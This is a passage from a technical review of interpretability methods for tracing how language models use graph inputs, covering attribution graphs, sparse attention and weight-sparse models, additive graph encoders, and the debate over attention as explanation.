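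Similar merging appeared across the dataset. In sparser graphs, the model usually picked out the relevant edges in layer 1 or 2, and in denser graphs it relied more on layer 3. The evidence for merging is the traces and a score for how many of the traced tokens are relevant to the answer. This evidence is weaker than causal scrubbing because it doesn't show what removing the merged feature would do to the answer.

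Dai and colleagues also found that the model had memorized edges during training. They had taken all the training graphs from one larger graph, so the same edges appeared repeatedly. When they gave the trained model a single node and no edge list, it could name that node's neighbours in the larger graph.

They then tracked how this memory developed. When the larger graph had 10 nodes, the model learned to write correct paths from the start and goal alone before it learned to keep to the edges in the prompt. When it had 50 nodes, more of the model's paths were valid in the larger graph than in the prompt, so some of its answers must have used edges that were not in the prompt.

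The cause of an answer can lie outside the input graph. Suppose the edge 4→5 is both in the prompt and in the model's memory. Deleting it from the prompt may leave the answer unchanged. The experimenter would correctly conclude that the listed edge was not a causal input under that change, but the model may still have used the link between 4 and 5 by recalling it from training.

Language models have often already learned the facts in a knowledge graph they are given. For example, a model has probably learned in training that aspirin treats headaches before a retrieval program puts that triple in the prompt, so it could answer correctly without using the triple. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using invented names or random node numbers, but then they are no longer testing how the model uses a graph of real facts.

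### The cost of going further

The method of Saparov and colleagues needs a very large number of runs. They give the total as

```
runs = L × n² × m × F
```

where L is the number of layers, n the number of tokens, m the number of prompts and F the number of input features changed. With six layers and 128 tokens, this is 6 × 128², or 98,304 runs for each prompt and feature. Changing each of 41 node numbers and 128 positions would bring the total to about 16.6 million runs for one prompt. That is possible only because the model is tiny.

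The table applies the same formula to a model with 32 layers, as in Llama-3.1-8B. It uses the prompt lengths that Wang and colleagues, and Tran and Saparov, reported for their graphs.

| Model and prompt | Runs for each prompt and feature |
|---|---|
| 6 layers, 128 tokens | 98,304 |
| 32 layers, 200 tokens (a sparse graph of 10 nodes) | 1.28 million |
| 32 layers, 117,000 tokens (a sparse graph of 10,000 nodes) | 438 billion |
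| 32 layers, 200,000 tokens (a long citation prompt) | 1.28 trillion |

At one run per second, the last figure comes to about 40,000 years. A causal mask would roughly halve the number of weights to test, but the formula assumes one head per layer, and large models have many. Some of these tests are surely unnecessary, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

Attribution graphs take much less computation because they don't require a separate run for every weight. Since the contributions are linear, a single backward pass, the kind of calculation used in training, gives all the contributions to a feature. Most of the computation goes into training the transcoders beforehand. Those for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features.

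Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *GraphGhost*, using models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and two models fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek, a larger reasoning model. Their method, also called GraphGhost, starts from the final answer and traces which tokens contributed to it. If the model wrote any of those tokens while reasoning, the method traces what contributed to them in turn, until it reaches the question.

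One question took half an hour to three hours on an H200, a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, 2,000 prompts, the number Saparov and colleagues analysed, would take 1,000 to 6,000 hours.

To test the traces, the experimenters kept only the tokens GraphGhost had identified and had another language model judge whether the answer stayed the same. For a given number of tokens, those chosen by GraphGhost preserved the answer more often than those chosen at random or by attention. On the mathematics questions, attention did about as well as random choice. On a set of science questions, GraphGhost was the only method that preserved more than half of Qwen3-0.6B's answers.

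These results are encouraging, but the comparison favors GraphGhost because the attention method simply averaged all the heads in the last layer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already shown that attention predicts influence much better once an experimenter learns which heads are reliable.

In a second test, the experimenters ranked pairs of a token and a layer by their importance across many traces, set the corresponding vectors inside the models to zero, and recorded how often the answer changed.

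| Model | Average for ranks 1–10 | Average for ranks 11–20 | Most disruptive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 25% | 84% |

Higher-ranked pairs had more effect, although the difference was small in Llama-3.1-8B. But the last column shows that the most disruptive pair in all three models was a space in the final layer, which is an unlikely place to find a step of reasoning.

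Setting a vector to zero is also a cruder test than patching, because zero may be a value the vector never takes in normal use. When the experimenters zeroed the vector for the word "the" at one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the model switched from English to Chinese in the middle of an answer. Doing the same at another layer made it repeat the same phrase endlessly. The model's ability to write properly evidently depended on those vectors, but this doesn't show that they carried the reasoning.

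The questions for these larger models were math word problems, logic puzzles and science questions, none of which included an input graph. GraphGhost's only test on edge lists used another five-layer model trained from scratch. The evidence that tracing recovers a search through a graph therefore still comes from small, specialized models.

### Short chains in a small language model

The closest thing to a recovered reasoning chain in an ordinary language model involves memorized facts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first recall Texas and then Austin, a chain with the same shape as 4→5→7. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) traced 100 such questions in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters.

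An attribution graph contains many features with similar meanings. Researchers usually sort these into groups by hand, which can take one or two hours per graph. Patel and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to do this at a cost of 3 to 61 cents. It found a group for the intermediate place, such as Texas, in 97 of the 100 graphs. Of the other three, two contained suitable features that it missed, and one contained none.

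In Gemma itself, switching off the group of features for the intermediate place made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the features' strength made it more likely. This is good evidence that the model passes through an intermediate step and that the step can be found automatically.

However, the chain has only one intermediate step, and the researchers knew in advance what it should be. A search through an edge list may have many steps and several plausible routes. On arithmetic questions, the automatic labels were too coarse to show structure that earlier work had found. Most public work of this kind also uses small models. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, the open-source software for attribution graphs first supported Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, and later Qwen3-4B.

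### What a trace leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues tested their substitute without corrections by replacing all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer language model with the best transcoder they had trained for it. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted easily. In an attribution graph, the error nodes make the output match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the substitute works in the same way as the original.

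The complete graph is also too large to read. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

Some researchers propose avoiding transcoder error by studying the model's own neurons, the individual units in the middle of a feed-forward layer. The objection has been that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead examined what each neuron adds to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise conclude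 that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. If these findings hold for prompts with many edges, the overlap described in the previous section may be less of an obstacle than it seemed. However, the findings concern feed-forward layers, and an explanation must also cover attention.

Attention may be the more serious gap for graphs. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed, so their graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In one of their examples, a model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention.

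In a search, most of the computation determines where the model attends. In the tree model, the head in layer 2 copies 5 to the last position because the goal, 7, matches the end of 5→7. An attribution graph with fixed attention would show the 5 arriving, but could attribute little or none of this to the goal. A reader would see that the model used 5→7, but not why it chose that edge over 6→8. Patching can reveal the goal's role if the experimenter lets the attention weights change.

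*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to cover how attention is computed. If the vectors of two tokens are sums of features, the attention score between the tokens is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. In the tree model, the important pair might be "the goal is 7" at the last position and "this edge ends in 7" at the edge. The difficulty is again the number of possibilities, since two tokens with 100 active features each give 10,000 pairs for a single head.

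Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

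Explaining one answer about one graph is a much smaller task than explaining a model completely, so these decisions leave open whether researchers can do it. One of Lindsey's reasons also makes such work more urgent. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of the steps behind its answers can be found only inside the model.

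## The view that models should be built so that their use of the graph can be read

Training rewards a language model for predicting text well, whether or not anyone can follow how it does so. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that this limits every method of tracing, because even a perfect trace of a complicated computation is complicated. In an attribution graph, for example, dozens of attention components can affect a single arrow between two features. Draye and colleagues therefore changed the model so that there would be less to trace.

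### Closing most of the attention connections

Since softmax can never close a route completely, Draye and colleagues add a gate for each pair of tokens, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

```
P(gate(i, j) = 1) = sigmoid(q_i · k_j)
output(i)         = Σ_{j ≤ i} gate(i, j) a(i, j) v_j
```

Here q_i and k_j are the head's query and key vectors, and a(i, j) v_j is the usual attention term. The sigmoid turns the match between the two tokens into a probability that the gate opens. Training then solves this problem:

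```
minimize    the expected number of open gates
subject to  prediction loss ≤ τ
```

The limit τ is slightly above the original model's loss. The training procedure gradually increases the pressure to close gates while the loss is below τ, and eases it when the loss rises above τ. Draye and colleagues call the method post-training because it starts from an existing model. On one graphics processor, it took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

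Afterwards, only 0.22% of the attention connections in GPT-2 and 0.44% of those in OLMo-7B were open on average. If these percentages count only the pairs that the causal mask allows, a GPT-2 head keeps about 5 of its 2,080 connections on a 64-token input. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B. The OLMo-7B increase is equivalent to giving the right next token a probability of 0.48 instead of 0.50.

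The attention sink also nearly disappeared from the later layers of GPT-2. This fits the earlier explanation of sinks, since a head with nothing useful to collect can now close its gates instead of attending to the first token.

To measure circuits, Draye and colleagues looked for the fewest components that preserved 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all tasks and both models, circuits in the sparse versions had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. In GPT-2's attribution graphs, explaining 90% of an arrow took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens with the sparse version.

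With closed gates, we could answer questions about a graph that we can't answer from attention weights. In the earlier rollout example, 0.24 of the flow into node 7 came from node 4, along three routes. If the gates from node 4 to node 7 were closed in both layers, two of those routes would be blocked, and the remaining 0.075 could only have gone through node 5.

However, training closes a gate because the model can predict text well without it, not because the input graph lacks an edge there. None of the tasks involved a graph. The longest prompts, of up to 8,192 tokens, tested whether a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B could find a hidden item. It did about as well as a dense version, but finding a hidden item doesn't require following links.

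### Removing most of the weights

Sparse attention leaves the problem of superposition unsolved, because an open gate still passes on whatever mixture of features a vector contains.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to reduce the mixing by setting most of a model's weights to zero. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many entries. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix, gradually lowering the number kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

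They then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they isolated a circuit by training an on/off switch for every node of the network, such as a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. A node that is off is fixed at its average value on ordinary text. The training penalized task errors and the number of nodes left on.

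At the same level of error, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from a dense model that predicted text equally well. Disabling a circuit alone badly damaged the network's performance on that circuit's task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

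Another circuit comes closer to following a path. It lets the model recall whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the name "current" to the token for the variable's value, and a later head finds that name and copies the value to the end. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model starts with a similar copying step. But the parts of the "current" circuit have 100 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues say the circuit may be hard to understand without prompts designed for the task.

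One circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the text. This explanation predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Longer lists did make the full model fail, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

A small circuit can still misrepresent the model it came from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication on three other tasks, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to learn this rule.

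Another task in the replication was to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

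The same could happen with graphs. Suppose that in every pruning prompt, the reachable nodes have an arrow pointing to them and the others have none. Pruning might then return a circuit for the crude rule "yes if an arrow points to the node", even if the full model follows paths. The replication attributes the problem to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues had said that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

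Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later tested the parts of sparse models without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. The rule passed for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model and 0.4% of those from Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in sparse models still have no short description that passes the test.

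In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In each feed-forward layer of a small model trained on children's stories, only 8 of 8,192 neurons could be active at each token. Another language model described what individual neurons respond to, then used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons, compared with 60.5% for those of a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

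### Adding up what each node contributes

Designs made for graphs can start from the nodes themselves. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, modified G-Retriever, which supplies a retrieved graph both as one token and as text. They replaced its graph neural network with an encoder whose output is built from a sum with a separate term for each node:

```
c_j   = f(x_j) × Σ_i  ρ( 1 / (1 + dist(j, i)) ) / n(j, i)
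total = c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_N
```

Here x_j is the vector for node j's text, and f is a learned network that turns it into a number. The distance dist(j, i) is the number of edges on the shortest path between j and i, and n(j, i) is the number of nodes that are as far from i as j is. The learned function ρ sets how influence changes with distance. The contribution c_j is part of the encoder's calculation, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards.

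Take the path 4→5→7, ignoring edge direction, and suppose that ρ leaves its input unchanged and that f is 0.9 for nodes 4 and 7 and 0.1 for node 5. The contributions are then about 1.43 for node 4, 0.20 for node 5 and 1.43 for node 7, which add up to 3.05.

Deleting node 5 disconnects node 4 from node 7, so that each contributes only 0.9 and the total falls to 1.8. This loss of 1.25 is about six times node 5's contribution. A node's exact share of the output is therefore not the same as the effect of removing it, and a node with a small share can still be an important causal input.

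Kor Sade and colleagues tested the encoder with Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions. The table shows how often the first answer was correct when they retrieved nodes one step, or up to three steps, from the starting points. GAT, GCN and GIN are ordinary graph neural networks.

| Encoder | One step | Up to three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 29.7% | 28.2% |
| GCN | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| GIN | 29.2% | 34.1% |
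| Additive encoder | 28.5% | 29.3% |
| Additive encoder, text of its top 25 nodes only | 25.7% | 21.2% |

The additive encoder performed nearly as well as the other encoders, except on the larger graphs, where GIN did noticeably better. Kor Sade and colleagues attribute that gap to the additive form, which limits how the encoder can represent interactions between nodes.

When the prompt described only the 25 nodes with the largest contributions (last row), accuracy on the larger graphs fell by more than a quarter. Kor Sade and colleagues attribute this to the loss of "bridge" nodes, which contribute little themselves but connect the important ones. In the one question they examined in detail, three of about 200 nodes made up roughly 60% of the total importance, and removing the bridges split the graph into disconnected pieces. The discarded nodes may also have included correct answers to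 other questions, which would be a simpler explanation for the drop.

Either way, the language model was using text about nodes that the encoder scored low. The encoder's scores explain only the encoder's output. They may not carry over even to the graph token, because a projector produces that token from the encoder's output, and contributions need not add up after a nonlinear step. The language model then combines the token with the text through ordinary dense attention. It may not use the token at all, as the earlier experiments with tokens from the wrong graph suggest.

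The contributions are still useful for finding faults. If they come mostly from irrelevant nodes, something went wrong in retrieval or encoding. If they come mostly from the right nodes but the answer is wrong, the fault is probably in a later step.

### Limiting attention by distance in the graph

A designer can also build the input graph into the language model's attention. Guan and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B on the same node classification task. They let each node's token attend only to nodes within k edges of it. No two nodes were more than four edges apart, so k = 4 was the same as the full causal window.

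| Window | WikiCS | Roman-Empire | Amazon-Ratings | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 78.15% | 83.12% | 45.95% | 80.49% |
| k = 2 | 78.90% | 82.87% | 44.67% | 82.89% |
| k = 3 | 77.96% | 81.68% | 45.46% | 83.36% |
| k = 4 (full causal window) | 77.49% | 80.73% | 45.19% | 82.92% |

On each dataset, at least one restricted window did better than the full one, but the best value of k varied and most of the gains were small. On PubMed, where rearranging the outer connections had hardly affected accuracy, the narrowest window lowered it by more than two points.

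Restricted windows require changes to the model's attention code, so Guan and colleagues also tried training with one window and testing with another. They report that training at k = 2 or k = 3 and then testing with the full window beats training with the full window. Their WikiCS results support this only for k = 3, which gave 77.82%, while k = 2 gave 74.97%.

The window rules out some routes within a single layer. With k = 1 in the running example, the token for node 7 can attend to 5 but not directly to 4, 6 or 8. Over several layers, information can travel further, up to one window per layer. With k = 2, information about node 8 can reach node 4 in one layer and node 7 in the next, if the tokens come in an order that the causal mask allows. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a window of two edges excludes very little by the last layer. As with a graph neural network, excluding some nodes doesn't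 identify the cause among the rest.

Weaver, a 2026 design, uses graph distance less strictly. According to *Weaving Graph over Tokens*, it builds graph distances into the rotary position encoding, so connected nodes count as close even if their text is far apart. It also adapts the causal mask to the graph and needs no separate encoder. On graphs where connected nodes tend to belong to different classes, it improved on earlier text-generating graph language models by up to 30%.

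Weaver is meant to improve performance, not interpretability. Because it has no encoder, nothing blends the nodes together before the language model starts, which removes one obstacle to explanation. But the distances only make some attention more likely, and later layers can still mix the information the attention heads collect.

### The cost, and the dense models already in use

The most serious objection to sparse weights is that they limit a model's capability. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025)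 adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as difficult.

Other kinds of sparsity have smaller downsides. The gates of Draye and colleagues reduce accuracy very little in a model with 7 billion parameters, although they simplify only attention. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a model can make up for having an eighth as many active neurons if its feed-forward layers are about 2.3 times as wide. They fitted that estimate to models with only five layers, so it may not hold for large ones.

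The other difficulty is that almost all language models in use are dense, and a readable substitute may work differently. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in GPT-2 before and after sparse post-training, and only 40–50% were the same. For individual attention connections, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They regard this as the expected result of reorganizing the computation. That is a good reply if people then use the sparse model, but the sparse model's circuit can't explain an answer the original model gave.

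Gao and colleagues tried to connect dense and sparse models with "bridges", learned maps that translate the internal values of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on the end of a line of code. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

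Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, instead retrains an existing dense model so that one chosen behaviour depends on fewer connections between its components. Each round cuts the connections that seem least important, then trains a small set of added weights until the reduced model matches the original's output probabilities. The procedure undoes any cut that does too much damage to the behaviour or to general text prediction. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one found by a leading method that does not change the weights. On average it was 8.1 times smaller.

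A circuit can match the original model's outputs without doing the same computation, so Senthil Kumar also checked the circuits against the original models. In 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible, the condensed circuit predicted the original model's errors better than an ordinary circuit of the same size. On a closely studied task, earlier researchers had already documented the roles of 17 of the 24 attention heads that the condensed circuit kept.

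Like activation patching, the method needs pairs of prompts with different answers, which are easy to make from edge lists. But the experiments tested only four behaviours, all in ordinary text or code tasks, so it is still unknown whether a search through a graph can be condensed in this way.

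## Do the tokens that stand out cause the answer?

Most language models in use have neither gates nor sparse weights, so anyone explaining an answer is likely to start by looking at which tokens receive the most attention and which have unusually large numbers in their internal vectors, since both are easy to record. The views described so far first differ on whether those tokens caused the answer. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, at first about much simpler models.

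### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models with a single attention layer. A recurrent network read a text in both directions and produced one vector per word. The attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and the model used the average to classify the text or answer a question about it. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the words, which suggested that the most heavily weighted words had produced the answer.

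Jain and Wallace reasoned that if this were true, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different answers. To test the agreement, they removed one word at a time and ranked the words by how much the output changed. On film reviews, the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by attention was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings. When they instead ranked words by how strongly the output responded to small changes in each one, the correlation with attention was 0.37. This second correlation rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately. They suspected that the correlations were low in the recurrent network because each of its vectors could contain information from every word in the text. In a transformer, dense attention also mixes information from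 different words into each vector.

They then changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. One exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words were nearly enough to identify the positive cases, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

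Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the second experiment. A model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, so perhaps no trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation does not make the original one false.

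They therefore trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked, though the attention weights could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found. Next, they gave each model's attention weights to a simple network that saw every word in isolation. The table gives this network's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Film reviews |
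|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most in the table, so they did contain information about which words matter for the task. However, a word can be informative about the task without this particular model relying on it. Explaining one answer requires evidence that the model relied on the word, which the table doesn't provide.

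Much of the disagreement came from what each side meant by an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful one, which identifies the words responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some users want only a plausible account, and that attention can provide one. They agreed that their own imitation models were a reason for caution for anyone seeking a faithful account. They also found that some of the tasks were poor tests of either position. When they set all the attention weights equal, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights added little to performance on that task.

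According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the debate did not settle whether attention is interpretable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the debate pushed researchers towards changing attention heads and observing the result. This approach has settled the narrower point that, in language models, a plain average over heads can be a poor guide to what the model uses, even when some individual heads are informative. The removal experiments of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, described earlier, showed this for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model.

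### Why a large weight can have a small effect

An attention weight is only one of the two factors that determine what a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, combine both in the size of the term that token j adds to a head's output:

```
f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O
size of token j's term = a(i, j) × |f(x_j)|
```

Here f(x_j) is the vector that the head takes from token j, apart from some constant terms, and |f(x_j)| is its length. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a term of size 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 adds a term of size 0.5, more than five times as much, but a heatmap of the weights would highlight the first token.

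Kobayashi and colleagues measured both factors in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The marker that separates passages received very large weights, but its vectors were short, which tended to cancel the effect of the weights. Across all heads, weight and length had a correlation of −0.69 for this marker but were almost uncorrelated (−0.06) for ordinary words. In most heads, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around the average, so extreme cases like the example above mainly involve special tokens. In the most variable head, though, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

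BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones. If current models do the same, the arrows and line breaks in an edge list would contribute less than their attention weights suggest. It still wouldn't be safe to ignore them, because Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model stored partial paths at commas.

The size of a term is a better measure than the weight alone, but it can also mislead. The terms (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) are both large but cancel out. A term may also point in a direction that later layers don't use. *Beyond Correlation* (2026), which studies models that process images, proves that attention weights alone cannot determine how much a token matters. For example, if two small networks have all their queries and keys set to zero, both give every token the same weight. Suppose one network reads out the direction of a certain token's vector and the other reads out a perpendicular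 direction. Deleting that vector changes only the first network's output, even though the weights are identical in both networks before and after the deletion.

Raising a token's attention weight need not change a model's behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention that small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. This had no clear effect on GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, seemed to harm Llama-3.2-3B, and had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in a fourth model. Yet adding commas at clause boundaries improved predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain rather than how much attention they receive.

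The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. It confirmed the extra attention only for tokens five positions away, but the effects that didn't appear were at distances of 40 to 90. It also changed every head at once, which could hide a benefit from changing only a few. Liu and colleagues improved results by turning down the attention sink, which shows that changing attention weights sometimes matters a great deal.

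### Information carried by the smallest weight

Saparov and colleagues found that at some layers of their small search model, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the model used the information from that one. This reverses the usual reading of an attention map, in which the tokens that receive the most attention are taken to matter most.

A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose there are five tokens, each with its own entry in the vector, as in their model. The head's output is then just the list of its attention weights:

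```
equal attention to all five:    (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20)
attention to all but the last:  (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.00)
```

The last entry differs from equal attention by 0.20, and each of the others by only 0.05. A later layer can identify the last token because it received no attention, yet on a heatmap that token would be the only one that looked irrelevant.

The usual experiment, setting the small weight to zero, would also miss it, because the weight is already zero or close to it. Raising the weight to match the others makes attention equal again and removes the information, which is why Saparov and colleagues tested both lowering and raising every weight. Large language models, whose features overlap, may rarely work this way, but the example shows that a token can matter even when it gets almost no attention.

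### Shuffling the connections of a real graph

In graph language models, the most direct evidence comes from the shuffling experiment of Guan and colleagues, described earlier, which changed the graph and measured both attention and accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify a node from its own token, the tokens of up to eight neighbours, and the tokens of up to eight neighbours of each of those. They damaged the graph at four levels, from swapping sets of outer nodes between inner ones (level 1) to substituting unrelated nodes (level 4). Accuracy on PubMed hardly changed at levels 1 and 2, while accuracy on Roman-Empire fell sharply at level 4.

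Amazon-Ratings is a network of products that customers often buy together, and the task was to predict a product's average rating. The results depended on the language model.

| Damage | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 45.4% | 45.2% |
| Level 1 | 39.8% | 45.4% | 45.2% |
| Level 2 | 39.8% | 45.0% | 39.9% |
| Level 3 | 39.8% | 41.4% | 38.9% |
| Level 4 | 39.1% | 39.4% | 37.4% |

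Swapping sets of outer nodes lowered Llama 2's score by five points but did not change the score of Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama. So results from any one model are not enough to conclude that language models ignore this kind of structure.

The attention weights hardly changed when the graph was damaged. On Roman-Empire, the first neighbour gave the central node an average weight of 0.023 both when the graph was intact and when unrelated nodes had replaced the real ones, although accuracy was 23 points lower after the replacement. Among the eight neighbours, the only large change was in the seventh, whose weight fell from 0.011 to 0.006 when Guan and colleagues shuffled inner and outer nodes together (level 3). These are averages, and the weights in individual heads may have changed more. But it was impossible to tell from the averages whether a model's neighbours were useful, because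 nearly the same weights were applied to different content.

Guan and colleagues also compared attention before and after fine-tuning. Afterwards, neighbours attended more to the central node on Roman-Empire, where the connections mattered, and less on datasets where the connections didn't seem to matter. This shift may reflect what the model learned, but four datasets are too few to show that the change in attention caused the change in accuracy.

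### Whether the text was enough

Guan and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to model relationships between nodes. Another possible reason for PubMed's steady accuracy is that the model could recognize a paper's topic without knowing how the other papers were connected.

Guan and colleagues mention a comparison that might help to decide between these explanations, but they give no figures for it. Graph neural networks that can distinguish fine differences in structure kept losing accuracy as the damage increased, which suggests that the connections contained something usable. The restriction to such networks matters because a simpler one can miss a change in the connections. Suppose inner nodes B and C have outer neighbours b and c. A graph neural network that only adds vectors gets B + b + C + c, and it gets the same sum after b and c trade places. A lack of reaction to the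 swap is therefore not unique to language models.

Xu, You and Ma (2025) make more useful comparisons in *When Structure Doesn't Help*. They trained LLaGA with its usual tree of neighbours and then with the central node alone. PubMed accuracy was 92.6% with the neighbours and 94.8% without them. In a second design, they replaced the graph neural network that prepares the tokens with a plain network that processes each node separately. On PubMed, the plain network scored 94.8%, while three graph neural networks scored between 91.4% and 92.2%.

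PubMed is therefore a poor test of whether a language model can use edges, since the central paper's text is enough for nearly all the right answers. Cora and Citeseer, two other citation networks, are slightly better tests, because the full tree of neighbours raised LLaGA's accuracy by between two and three points on each.

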